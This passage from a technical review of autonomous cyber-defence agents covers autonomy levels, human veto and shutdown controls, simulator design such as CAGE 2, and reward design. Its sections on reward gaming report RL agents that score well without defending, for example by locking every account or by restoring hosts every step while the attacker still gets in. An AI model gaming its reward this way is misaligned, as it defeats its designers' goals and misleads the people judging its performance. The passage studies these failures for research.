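| Yaich and colleagues | Assistant: recommends | Auto-Pilot: carries out scripted actions; Companion: reasons with the operator | Operator: decides and acts within delegated limits |
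| *Self-Healing by design* | Low: mainly records events | Medium: makes limited changes and asks before several others | High: changes the system's configuration and response rules |
| Kang and colleagues | Proposes actions | Takes actions that people can quickly undo | Takes high-impact actions that people authorised in advance and review afterwards |

Level numbers are not equivalent across schemes. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has six levels, and in its example of a system aiming for Level 4, a human supervisor oversees the agents' choices. At Level 4 in Mohsin and colleagues' scheme, analysts do not intervene in routine operations. A vendor's claim to have reached "Level 4" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor names the scheme.

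A single level of automation also describes a whole system poorly. Yaich and colleagues note that many organisations already let software isolate an infected machine under set conditions, but leave people to judge how an attack affects the business. They divide the work of an operations centre into 29 functions. Automation best suits functions that are quick, undemanding and done by one person, and they find that few of the 29 meet all three conditions.

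Mohsin and colleagues try to calculate autonomy for each task with a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

In the formula, A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two λ values are weights. Trust depends on how well the system explains itself, its past performance and its uncertainty. If both weights are 0.5, blocking a known malicious address, with C and R at 0.2 and T at 0.5, gives an autonomy of 0.90. Revoking every employee's login, with C at 0.6, R at 1 and T at 0.9, gives 0.92. The far more dangerous action gets slightly more autonomy because trust in the system is higher. When T reaches 1, autonomy is 1 however great the risk. The formula reasonably summarizes the opposing effects of trust and risk, but nobody should use it to grant permissions without a separate limit on harm.

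Lohn and colleagues suggest setting authority by the complexity of each action and the impact of a mistake. Kang and colleagues make authority depend on the circumstances as well. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself. For a defending agent, it is a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

What an agent may do alone can depend on the kinds of equipment and accounts involved, the time period, the sensitivity of the data and the possible responses. In one example, an agent may isolate a test machine during normal hours, but needs approval from two people to isolate a customer-facing service. If it lacks current information about planned maintenance, it may only give advice. A strong sign of ransomware can temporarily widen its authority.

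The permissions also have to be specific. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), which concerns factories and other industrial sites, recommends a catalogue that lists each action's targets, side effects, required approval, maximum duration and method of reversal. Recording more traffic at one named gateway for 30 minutes is specific enough, but "block suspicious traffic" leaves the agent to decide what to block and for how long. A separate program then stops any action that breaks a fixed safety rule.

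### When approval takes longer than the attack

The usual argument for letting an agent act alone is that the attack will be over before anyone approves a response. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes for an attacker to move from the first machine to a second, and a fastest time of 27 seconds. A ten-minute approval would come in time for the average attack but too late for the fastest. In one of the paper's own tests, on a realistic network of virtual machines, an attacker took five protected files within two minutes while a rule-based defender dealt with a noisier attacker elsewhere.

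However, some attacks are slow enough that people can handle them themselves or adjust the agent's behaviour as it works. Lohn and colleagues note that moving large files takes time and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection.

Whether the agent should act at once also depends on how likely it is to be right. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to check an alert. Let L be the extra damage a real attacker would do in that time, and c the harm from wrongly isolating the host for the same ten minutes. If p is the probability that the host is compromised, the agent should isolate it before the operator has checked when pL is greater than (1 − p)c. After the single alert in the earlier example, p was about 30%, so L has to be more than 2.3 times c. That may well be true for a laptop with one user, but is much less likely for a server that the whole warehouse needs. If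 further evidence raises p to 90%, L needs to be only about a ninth of c. The calculation assumes that someone reverses a mistake after ten minutes. If nobody looks for ten hours, a wrong isolation does roughly 60 times as much harm.

Kang and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases in which only the response causes damage. In the first, an agent sees a program renaming many files on an important server, which looks like ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the service's account. But the program was carrying out an approved data migration, and customers lose the service. Logging, human override and recovery all pass the audit, but the agent had no record of the migration. The case also has a flaw that Kang and colleagues do not discuss. They treat the agent as limited to reversible actions, although elsewhere they class freezing such an account as a high-impact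 action. A company could make the same mistake by approving a playbook as a whole without checking each step.

In the second case, clocks drift during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes access across the whole organisation. Kang and colleagues would bar the agent from revoking access organisation-wide and let it use milder responses, such as slowing login attempts or asking for further proof of identity.

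Boboila and colleagues showed experimentally how badly an agent can choose. They gave raw security logs from a live attack to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and recorded its decisions without carrying them out. Of its 469 actions, 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine, and only 18 were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, chose the wrong machine in all 20 decisions sampled. When GPT-4o mini received a short summary of the evidence instead, it took four actions, all correct, and contained the attack. These failures are therefore stronger evidence against feeding a model raw logs than against agents in general, but they are a good reason to set limits that do not depend on the agent's judgement.

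Developers already give defensive agents less freedom than offensive ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that all the offensive systems it reviewed could carry out some actions themselves, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones, which mostly kept to lower-risk tasks. The difference is partly deliberate, since an attacker does not have to keep the victim's services running. The need for speed is a strong reason to let an agent take brief, reversible actions alone on unimportant hosts, but a weak reason to let it take actions that stop a whole organisation, because a mistake there can do more harm than the delay.

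### What "not replacing" people means

Tholl and colleagues say that ACO is meant to work alongside operators rather than replace them, but they give no evidence for this. Their own inspection tool gives an operator no way to approve, veto or reverse an agent's actions on a live network. Their statement describes what they hope the field will do, and they could have said the same about an agent that nobody could stop.

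An agent can be designed to keep people in control. Lohn and colleagues say that operators must be able to see what an agent is doing, redirect it and shut it down, and that the agent must keep records for later review. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to halt it, and they do not count a dashboard as oversight unless a qualified person can understand the action and override it in time. A buyer can test each of these features before installing the agent.

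No feature of the software can guarantee that people keep their jobs. Kott and the ARCD programme both start from a shortage of defenders, which suggests that agents would fill gaps. But if an agent lets five operators protect twice as many hosts, an employer could instead use fewer operators to protect the same number. Lohn and colleagues expect agents to help fill the skills gap, and they advise organisations to consider the effects on their workforce. Yaich and colleagues add a thirtieth function to their list, supervising and adjusting agents, which would create new work for people. Autonomous agents were still not in practical use when Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024, so there were no staffing records from which to judge which effect was larger.

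Yaich and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone, particularly when making decisions. Even so, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) finds that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. An organisation that wants people and agents to work together has to decide which of them makes each decision, then check that the arrangement works.

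### Eight actions in one warehouse

The freight company can now set its agent's authority action by action. If people can quickly undo an action and a mistake would do little harm, the agent may act alone. If a mistake would do more harm but delay is dangerous, the agent may act unless someone vetoes the action. The agent needs approval for actions that destroy something or stop an important service. It may only advise on actions that could disable the whole company.

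| Action | Can people undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Urgency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record more detail on one host for 30 minutes | Yes, at once | Almost none | Medium | Alone |
| Block one internet address for an hour | Yes, at once | Low: a supplier may lose access | High | Alone |
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, in minutes | Low: one person stops work | High | Alone, up to three laptops |
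| Lock one employee's account | Yes, in minutes | Medium: the employee cannot use any host | High | Unless vetoed within two minutes |
| Isolate the dispatch server | Yes, but not the missed deliveries | High: lorries cannot leave | High | After approval |
| Restore a laptop | No: unsaved files and evidence disappear | Medium | Low once the laptop is isolated | After approval |
| Reset the main administrator's password | Not reliably | High: services that use the old password fail | High | Advice only |
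| Revoke every employee's login | Only over several hours | Very high: the company stops | Seldom high | Advice only |

Boboila and colleagues explain that their agent leaves changing a stolen administrator password to a person because copies of it may sit in service settings and scheduled tasks across the network, nobody can reliably list them all during an attack, and the company may need the same account to recover. The agent could block the account from logging in over the network while it alerts the operator, but the company would have to add that action to its list and give it its own level.

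The table needs some further rules. After isolating three laptops, the agent must stop and ask, because isolating laptops one at a time could shut the warehouse just as one large action could. A playbook that combines several actions needs the strictest authority that any of its steps requires. The agent may never isolate its own machine or the detector it relies on. During a planned data migration, it may advise on the hosts involved but not act on them.

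At two in the morning, no operator is on duty to veto the agent's actions. If the agent suspects that someone has stolen a dispatcher's password, it therefore asks the user for a second proof of identity instead of locking the account. If it suspects that the dispatch server is compromised, it blocks the outside address that the server is contacting and telephones the person on call. These measures may not stop a determined attacker, and the managers have to decide whether the remaining risk justifies paying for a night shift.

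## Building the simulated network

An RL agent has to make many mistakes to learn. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders for 2.5 million steps on a simulated network of 13 hosts, and repeated the training 25 times for each kind of defender. If every step took a minute on a real network, one run would last nearly five years, and for much of that time the agent would be restoring servers more or less at random. In simulation, all the paper's experiments together took about 1,478 days of processor time, which can be split across several machines.

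Training on a company's own logs would avoid the wait and the damage, but logs alone cannot show what a defensive action does. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, proved this for a formal model of the network in the second CAGE challenge (CAGE 2). They imagine two networks of one host each, where the attacker always has full control and the service always runs. In one network the defender's score depends on the attacker's access, and in the other it depends on whether the service is running. The two networks produce identical logs, but cleaning the host would change the score only in the first. A defender can tell them apart only by knowing in advance how the network works or by trying the action. A simulator lets the defender try actions without the wait or the damage, and Hammar and colleagues note that nearly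 every method for autonomous defence assumes access to one.

### The CAGE 2 network

CAGE 2 opened in April 2022, according to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and it remains one of the most popular environments for training a single defending agent. Le and Stadler (2025) counted more than 35 methods for it in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*.

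The network supports a small factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets, which are sections separated by firewalls. The user subnet has five office machines, User0 to User4. The enterprise subnet has three servers, Ent0 to Ent2, and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run.

The attacker begins with full control of User0, and the defender can never remove it from there. User1 and User2 lead to Ent1, while User3 and User4 lead to Ent0. Either server leads to Ent2, which leads to the operational server. At each machine the attacker scans for services, exploits a flaw in one, and escalates its privileges to gain full control. Finding the office machines takes one step, taking over four machines takes twelve, and interrupting the factory's service takes one more, so the defender has at least 14 steps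 to stop the attack.

Two scripted attackers follow this pattern. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route. Meander starts without it and tries to take full control of every host in a subnet before moving to the next. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* also describes a third opponent that does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone.

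The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. Two of these, sleeping and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 each apply one of 11 operations to one of the 13 hosts. The operations are analysing the host, removing an intruder who has only an ordinary user's rights, restoring the host, and placing one of eight kinds of decoy.

The defender sees a row of 52 bits, four for each host. The Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a repaired version of CAGE 2 with a detailed guide, lists five patterns.

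| Four bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | No activity detected |
| 1 0 0 0 | Scan detected |
| 1 0 1 1 | Exploit detected in the last step |
| 0 0 1 1 | Exploit detected earlier |
| 0 0 1 0 | Defender tried to remove an intruder, with or without success |

Each of the 13 hosts shows the agent one of five patterns, so there are at most 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, different observations. Le and Stadler estimate that there are around 10³⁹ underlying states, so an enormous number of different states produce the same observation.

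### Six steps of an episode

Under the guide's rules, an episode against B-line could begin like this.

| Step | Attacker | Defender | User2's bits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the office machines | Places a decoy on Ent1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | Scans User2 | Sleeps | 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | Exploits User2 and gains a user's rights | Places a decoy on User2, too late | 1 0 1 1 |
| 4 | Escalates to full control of User2 | Tries to remove the intruder and fails | 0 0 1 0 |
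| 5 | Scans Ent1 | Analyses User2 and finds the intruder | 0 0 1 1 |
| 6 | Attacks the decoy on Ent1 and fails | Restores User2 | 0 0 0 0 |

The defender always detects a scan, and it detects most kinds of exploit 95% of the time. In Le and Stadler's model, a missed exploit looks like another scan, so the defender might have kept sleeping after step 3.

Step 4 hurts the defender most. Both sides choose without seeing the other's move, and under the guide's rules escalation takes priority over removal, so the intruder gains full control and the removal does nothing. In the original software, the defender still received a message that the removal had succeeded. If the defender had restored User2 instead, the restore would have taken priority over the escalation. By step 6 it has to restore the host anyway, which loses it a point and deletes the decoy from step 3. The attacker still has User0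 and can start again.

Researchers disagree about who moves first in CAGE 2. Bates and colleagues write that the attacker does, but Le and Stadler, who worked from the source code and their own experiments, write that the defender does. If Le and Stadler are right, the removal in step 4 throws the intruder out before it can escalate, so the same two choices have the opposite result.

### The network, its users and its attackers

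The sim-to-real gap is the set of differences that make an agent do worse outside its simulator. Hicks and colleagues divide it in two. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real network, including its users and attackers. The *modelling gap* comes from turning the network into an RL task, with a sequence of time steps, observations, actions and rewards. Training on a live network with real users and attackers would remove the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap. Hicks and colleagues based this framework on the experience of specialists at their workshop rather than on measurements of either gap.

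A team can simulate a network's machines as entries in a program, emulate them on virtual machines, or combine the two. Simulation is much faster, but an emulated machine runs a real operating system, which responds as it would in service. Hicks and colleagues are wary of building something in between, because it may add complexity without matching the real network any better. They recommend using a simple simulator and checking its results against real or emulated machines, and they cite NASimEmu, whose simulator and emulator share one interface.

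Errors in the simulator become *artefacts*, quirks of the software that an agent learns to use. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found several in CAGE 2. One kind of decoy could never be removed from a host. Only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, and on some hosts the detector missed far more attacks than it should have. An agent trained on that version might neglect a host because losing it carried no penalty. The agent would still score extremely well, and the problem would show up only when it was run again on other software.

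Leaving ordinary users out of the simulation makes training faster and the results easier to interpret. It also means every alert is genuine, so the agent never has to distinguish harmless odd events from attacks. Scripted users are an improvement and easy to add, although an agent may learn to recognise their routine. Logs from a real network give more varied behaviour, if the organisation has them and can share them. Language models could also generate user behaviour, and Hicks and colleagues want simulators to support this.

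CybORG has simulated users who cause false alarms, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). But the CAGE 2 score does not measure whether those users can work. A defender that restores healthy machines loses the same number of points for each one, whether the machine was idle or everyone was using it. A team can check whether an agent disrupts users needlessly by running it with no attacker present and counting the users it interrupts.

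An attacker that follows a fixed script makes failures easy to reproduce, which is why Hicks and colleagues accept one for early debugging. But the defending agent may learn the script instead of learning to defend. In CAGE 2, the B-line attacker never touches the three ordinary operational hosts, so a defender trained only against it gets no practice at protecting them. Several CAGE 2 entrants trained a separate defender for each attacker, plus a selector to identify which attacker was present. This was a sensible way to win the competition, but real intruders aren't limited to two known strategies.

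Instead of following a script, simulated attackers can act partly at random, switch strategies or learn alongside the defender. These attackers expose more weaknesses but make training less stable, because the defender's best response keeps changing. ARCD researchers had already trained new attackers against the CAGE 2 winner and shown how many weaknesses a scripted opponent can leave hidden. However, learning attackers can exploit simulator artefacts as readily as defenders can, so the defender may end up training against attacks that are impossible outside the simulator.

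### Time, observations and actions

On a real network, attackers, users and defenders can act at any time. Most simulators make them take turns, which keeps the program simple and makes it clear which action had which effect. But taking turns can also hide an intrusion. Bates and colleagues give an example from Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. The attacker holds three machines midway through a step, the defender cleans one, and the agent sees a result that reflects only the remaining two. On a real network, even a brief intrusion may give an attacker time to copy a file.

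Their remedy is to record whichever count is larger, the one taken during the step or the one taken at its end. They also trained agents with the attacker first, with the defender first, and in a random order that sometimes lets the attacker act twice in a row. Hicks and colleagues recommend this kind of test for anyone who keeps a turn-based simulator. They consider R3ACE, a continuous-time simulator, the better design, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

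In CAGE 2, rebuilding a server and placing a decoy each take one step. Equal steps suit the standard mathematics of RL, which discounts each step by the same amount. An agent trained this way may learn to restore hosts freely, but on a real network the attacker could move twice before the first restore finishes. In CAGE 4, a restore takes five steps, and according to the competition's own description, *cage challenge 4*, an agent cannot cancel an action it has chosen. This is more realistic, although operators can sometimes abandon a real restore.

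CAGE 2 episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps. A fixed ending keeps the total reward finite, and restarting lets the agent face important situations many times. But the agent also learns lessons that don't hold outside the simulation. Hammar and colleagues point out that analysing a host just before an episode ends is useless, because no time remains to act on the result. A real network has no last step, and some attackers wait inside one for months. For such cases, Hicks and colleagues suggest tasks with no fixed end, or a simpler formulation in which the agent decides at each moment only whether to intervene or carry on.

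The easiest way to give an agent observations is to copy facts straight from the simulator's memory. Yawning Titan, as Bates and colleagues used it, gives the agent the true compromise status of every machine. CAGE 2 is more realistic, but its agent never misses a scan and never gets a wrong result from an analysis. Hicks and colleagues call information that no real sensor could supply "magic" observations. These speed up learning and help show whether a task is solvable at all. But an agent that depends on them has not been trained to handle unreliable information, so its performance may collapse when it has to rely on an ordinary detector. Cyberwheel, a newer simulator, avoids this problem by building its observations from existing detection tools.

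Giving the agent too little information causes a less obvious failure. None of the five patterns in CAGE 2 shows where the defender has placed decoys, although any operator could keep a list of them. The agent may therefore place the same decoy twice, and it gets no direct sign that doing so had any effect. Some entrants added the decoy locations themselves. Hicks and colleagues advise that every valid action should have an effect the agent can observe, if operators could observe it in practice.

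**Actions.** Detailed actions give the agent more control, but broad ones are quicker to learn. CAGE 2's decoy actions are more detailed than is useful. Eight decoys on 13 hosts make 104 actions, but the guide's tables list only 33 combinations that suit the host, excluding User0, where the defender cannot act. An agent can waste much of its training on the rest. Designers can *mask* invalid actions, removing them from the agent's choices at each step. A mask must use only information that a real defender would have, or it gives the agent another magic observation.

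The simulator's designer has to decide how many points the agent loses for a compromised server or an hour of lost service. If these penalties are poorly chosen, the agent can learn bad habits even when the simulated machines, sensors and actions are realistic.

### Patch, Isolate and Unisolate

The freight company's agent would isolate laptops more often than it would do almost anything else, but CAGE 2 has no action for isolating a machine. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added three actions that operators commonly use.

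*Patch* represents updating vulnerable software. Each host has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an attempt to exploit it or escalate privileges on it will fail. The score starts at 0. Each patch adds 0.3, and each attempt subtracts 0.35. Two patches give a 60% chance of stopping the next attempt, after which the score falls to 0.25. The reduction represents what the attacker learns, and it prevents a defender from making a host invulnerable by patching it repeatedly. A real patch, however, permanently closes one flaw and leaves the others open, regardless of how often the host is attacked.

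*Isolate* disconnects a host from the network, so the attacker cannot attack it or use it to attack other hosts. The agent loses 0.2 points for isolating an office machine, 0.4 for one in the enterprise subnet and 0.5 for one in the operational subnet. *Unisolate* reconnects the host. Isolation only delays the intruder, which is still there after reconnection unless the defender has removed it in the meantime. This matches real practice well. Less realistically, the attacker also cannot escalate its privileges on an isolated host, although malware already running there might not need a connection to do so.

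Tholl and colleagues also removed the decoys, arguing that organisations should set them up in advance as a separate environment. This left the agent with six kinds of action: analyse, restore, remove, and the three new ones. They added each host's isolation and patch status to the observation so that it would show the effects of the agent's actions.

An agent trained with a standard RL algorithm learned policies of about equal quality in the original and modified networks. The modifications therefore did not make the task too hard to learn, but the experiment did not test whether they improved the agent's performance on a real network. Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that their 150-episode runs may have ended too early. At 32 steps per episode, each run lasted 4,800 steps, while Bates and colleagues used 2.5 million.

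### Choosing among simulators

| Simulator | Fidelity | Speed | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CybORG (CAGE 2) | Medium: named services, ports and exploits, but no real traffic | Slow for large training runs | Software bugs; a layout that is hard to change |
| CybORG++ and MiniCAGE | Much the same as CAGE 2, with bugs fixed | MiniCAGE runs about 15 to 950 times faster than CAGE 2 | Still one small network with simple attackers |
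| Yawning Titan | Low: machines are points on a graph | Built for quick experiments | Can reveal every compromise; can hide brief ones |
| PrimAITE | Higher than Yawning Titan: models the traffic each service needs | Faster than emulation | Needs many realistic files describing activity on each host |
| CyberBattleSim | Low: an abstract graph of machines and flaws | Faster than emulation | Microsoft built it to train attackers, and others had to add a learning defender |
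| Cyberwheel | Higher: observations come from detection tools, and it has an emulator | Fast in simulation, slow in emulation | Less outside scrutiny than CybORG |

Only the MiniCAGE figures come from timed comparisons. The other entries for speed follow from how much detail each program handles.

CybORG's first developers described it as a simulator with a matching emulator, but the public release contains only the simulator, as *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) points out. A team that uses it has to build its own emulated network to check the results. Cyberwheel's developers tried to extend CAGE 2, then gave up and started again. They listed six problems, which were the missing emulator, the fixed layout, weak attackers, observations that scale poorly, unused code and no way to watch an episode.

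MiniCAGE is fast because it drops CybORG's complex files and processes and runs many copies of the network at once. To check it, Emerson and colleagues tested three simple scripted defenders against each of the two attackers, running 500 episodes per pairing in both programs. The scores matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the main rules are the same, but weaker evidence that the programs agree in unusual situations, which a learning agent is more likely to reach than a script. MiniCAGE also merges the decoys into one action per host, so its agents face an easier choice than agents in CybORG.

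MiniCAGE is the most practical of the six for comparing learning algorithms, because it runs on a laptop and its results can be compared with years of published work. It is a poor choice for the freight company, whose 20 hosts have a different layout and whose agent must isolate machines and lock accounts. Hicks and colleagues expect any well-specified problem to need substantial changes to an existing simulator. The company could try out its ideas in Yawning Titan, hiding from the agent which hosts are actually compromised, and then move to PrimAITE or Cyberwheel and add the actions it needs. Before any long training run, its engineers should isolate and restore a few spare laptops, time each action, and put those times into the simulator.

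## Setting the goal: rewards and changing priorities

An RL agent learns its priorities only from its reward, so its designers have to set a penalty for every harm they want it to avoid. These penalties determine how much disruption the agent will cause to remove an attacker, and an operator usually cannot change them after training.

### The CAGE 2 reward

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the reward that a CAGE 2 defender receives at each step:

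r = −0.1(host_R − 1) − server_R − B_Restore − 10 R_Impact

Here host_R is the number of ordinary hosts the attacker controls and server_R the number of servers. B_Restore is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and R_Impact is 1 if the attacker interrupts the factory's service. Each is otherwise 0. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* explains that the formula subtracts one host because the defender can never remove the attacker from User0. The best possible reward is 0. Only machines under the attacker's full control count, so an intruder with an ordinary user's rights does not lower the reward.

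| What happens in the step | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls only User0 | −0.1 × (1 − 1) | 0 |
| The attacker also controls User2 | −0.1 × (2 − 1) | −0.1 |
| The defender restores User2 | 0 − 1 | −1 |
| The attacker controls User2 and Ent1 | −0.1 − 1 | −1.1 |
| The attacker controls User2, Ent1, Ent2 and the operational server, and interrupts the factory | −0.1 − 3 − 10 | −13.1 |

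Restoring User2 carries the same penalty as leaving it to the attacker for ten steps, whereas for an enterprise server the two penalties are equal after one step. The agent therefore has little immediate reason to clean office machines, although the attacker has to pass through them to reach the factory. Bates and colleagues point out other odd equivalences. Losing the operational server carries the same penalty as losing an enterprise server further from the target, and the penalty for losing an ordinary operational host is no larger than for losing an office laptop.

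The penalty for lost service depends on who causes it. The defender loses 10 points for each step in which the attacker interrupts the factory, but only 1 point for taking the operational server out of use to restore it. A larger penalty for the attacker's interruption may be right, since sabotage can do lasting damage, but the formula fixes the ratio at ten to one for every factory and every hour of the day. CAGE 4 also deducts a point per restore, although its published reward tables omit this penalty, according to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026).

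Two agents can also earn similar total rewards while defending the network in very different ways. Among the best CAGE 2 entries, one mostly analysed hosts and removed intruders, while two others relied on decoys.

### Gaming the reward

An agent *games* its reward, or "reward hacks", when it earns a high total without doing what its designers wanted. The agent that locks every user's account is an extreme case. Hicks and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. In addition to the reward, they recommend checking what happened on the network, such as which hosts the attacker reached.

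A small change in the reward values can reverse an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for reporting a real attack and loses points for a false alarm. In the earlier single-server example, about 30% of first alerts were genuine. Reporting such an alert gains points on average only if the penalty is below 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The best policy is therefore to report every such alert if the penalty is 0.4 and none if it is 0.5. A paper that mentions only "a penalty for false positives" could describe either agent. McFadden and colleagues found that 10 of the 66 papers they reviewed did not fully specify the reward.

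### Five rewards compared

Designers often add more penalties and bonuses to prevent bad behaviour. Bates and colleagues tested whether simpler rewards work better by comparing five reward designs in two simulators. Their earlier study, *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), had changed the size of the CAGE 2 penalties, with inconclusive results.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
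|---|---|---|
| Clean-network bonus | +1 if no host is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Disaster penalty | −1 if every host is compromised | −1 if the attacker interrupts the operational server |
| Bonus and penalty | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Penalty per host | −1 for each compromised host | Not tested |
| Penalties for hosts and actions | Also −0.5 for a restore and −0.25 for a decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

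The first three are *sparse* rewards, which give points in only a few kinds of situation. The last two are *dense* rewards, which respond to almost everything that happens.

Each Yawning Titan network was a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 hosts. The attacker entered at a fixed host, attacked in 90% of steps and always succeeded. The defender could scan, restore a host or, in the larger set of tests, place a decoy. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and order of moves, then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The main experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common algorithms for training these agents.

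Totals from different rewards are not comparable, so the study needed a separate measure. Bates and colleagues used the larger of the mid-step and end-of-step counts of compromised hosts, as described earlier, and called it the "ground truth score":

Score(t) = max(m_during, m_end)

Counting hidden compromises can greatly change how well an agent appears to perform. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the clean-network bonus restored a host at every step. They ended every step with a clean network and earned a perfect 100 points per episode, but the attacker broke in during 90% of the steps. Their ground truth score was 0.9, the best possible in that setting.

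The table shows the average number of compromised hosts per step when decoys are available. The "worst 5%" column is the average of the worst 5% of results, and "instability" measures fluctuations during training, in thousandths.

| Reward | 2 hosts | 20 hosts | 50 hosts | All sizes | Worst 5%, all sizes | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-network bonus | 0.60 | 1.87 | 9.75 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.11 |
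| Bonus and penalty | 0.92 | 0.69 | 6.58 | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.08 |
| Disaster penalty | 1.19 | 12.43 | 26.76 | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.09 |
| Penalty per host | 0.98 | 8.19 | 17.78 | 6.29 | 6.60 | 2.33 |
| Penalties for hosts and actions | 0.85 | 8.46 | 16.06 | 6.21 | 6.52 | 2.45 |

The rewards perform almost equally on two hosts but very differently on fifty. The published average of 8.73 hosts lost under the last reward on a five-host network must be wrong, but the advantage of the two best rewards on larger networks does not depend on it. Stable training does not ensure good defence, because the disaster penalty had low instability and the worst defence. Separate training runs did not clearly agree more closely under the sparse rewards. The spread between runs was 0.12 for both the clean-network bonus and the penalty per host, and 0.19 for the bonus and penalty together.

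The order of moves strongly affected the results. On 50 hosts with the attacker always first, all 25 agents trained on each of the two best rewards found the optimal policy, and none trained on a dense reward did. When the order was random, agents trained with both the bonus and the penalty lost an average of 18 hosts, compared with about 32 for agents trained on dense rewards. The best single agent lost fewer than one, so a good policy was possible, but a team might have to train many agents to find it.

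### Why the simpler rewards worked

The clean-network bonus matches the goal directly and doesn't require anyone to decide how many compromised laptops are worth one restore. It is also easy for the agent to find, because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. The reward is called "sparse" because few kinds of situation earn points, even though a good defender may earn the bonus at every step.

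As the agent improves, the attacker takes the whole network less often, so the disaster penalty becomes rarer and gives the agent less information about how to improve further. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend sparse rewards only when they match the goal and the agent can reach them often. They don't extend this advice to safety-critical tasks where the agent starts far from success.

They also tested whether the improvement came from using positive rewards. On ten hosts, they replaced the bonus with a reward of 0 for a clean network and −1 for any compromise. When the attacker moved first, all 25 agents still found the optimal policy. Turning the penalty per host into a bonus for each clean host did not produce the same improvement. But adding other constants to the bonus disrupted training until the team changed PPO's settings, even though adding a constant to every reward does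 not change the optimal policy.

The bonus also has a weakness, because an agent that has lost one host earns the same 0 as an agent that has lost fifty, so it has no immediate reason to limit the damage. It can earn the bonus again by recovering every host, but on a large network under heavy attack, that reward may be too distant to guide learning. Adding the disaster penalty may help for this reason, although the experiments did not isolate the cause.

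### Fewer restores without a charge

The results in MiniCAGE were more mixed. Its 13 hosts have different roles, and the average number of compromised hosts doesn't show which ones were compromised. The table gives counts per 100-step episode for the two best sparse rewards and the standard reward.

| Result | Clean-network bonus | Bonus and penalty | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compromised hosts | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
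| Average in the worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Full-control compromises of enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Interruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| All restores | 66.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Restores of user hosts | 62.9 | 62.9 | 16.3 |

The agents trained on the bonus restored machines less often than the standard agents, even though only the standard agents were penalized for restoring. This is probably because the bonus-trained agents kept restoring office machines, which held the attacker in the user subnet and left little to repair elsewhere. Under the standard reward, restoring an office machine incurs a larger penalty than leaving it compromised for a few steps. The standard agents let the attacker reach the enterprise subnet and then restored its hosts about 57 times per episode. Penalizing an action can therefore make an agent use it more, if the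 penalty discourages early action.

Still, 66 restores in 100 steps is low only by comparison. In Yawning Titan, agents given the same bonus used a restore on every step when the attacker moved first. When the defender moved first, they used fewer than one restore per episode because they relied on decoys instead. An agent that isn't penalized for restores will avoid them when another action works better, but it doesn't account for the disruption they cause to people's work.

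Bates and colleagues consider the bonus-trained policy better aligned with security, since office machines matter least. A factory manager might disagree, because the bonus-trained agents let the attacker interrupt the operational server about nine times as often as the standard agents did, and their worst results were worse. The ground truth score also reflects a value judgement, since it counts a laptop and the operational server equally.

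The standard agents were also a weak baseline. They lost about 99 points per episode by the CAGE 2 reward, while the best competition entries lost 11 to 14 against the same attacker. Bug fixes may explain part of the difference, and Bates and colleagues mostly used default training settings and did not search for better ones. The MiniCAGE result is therefore good evidence that the standard reward can mislead an agent, but weaker evidence that a well-trained agent would have the same faults.

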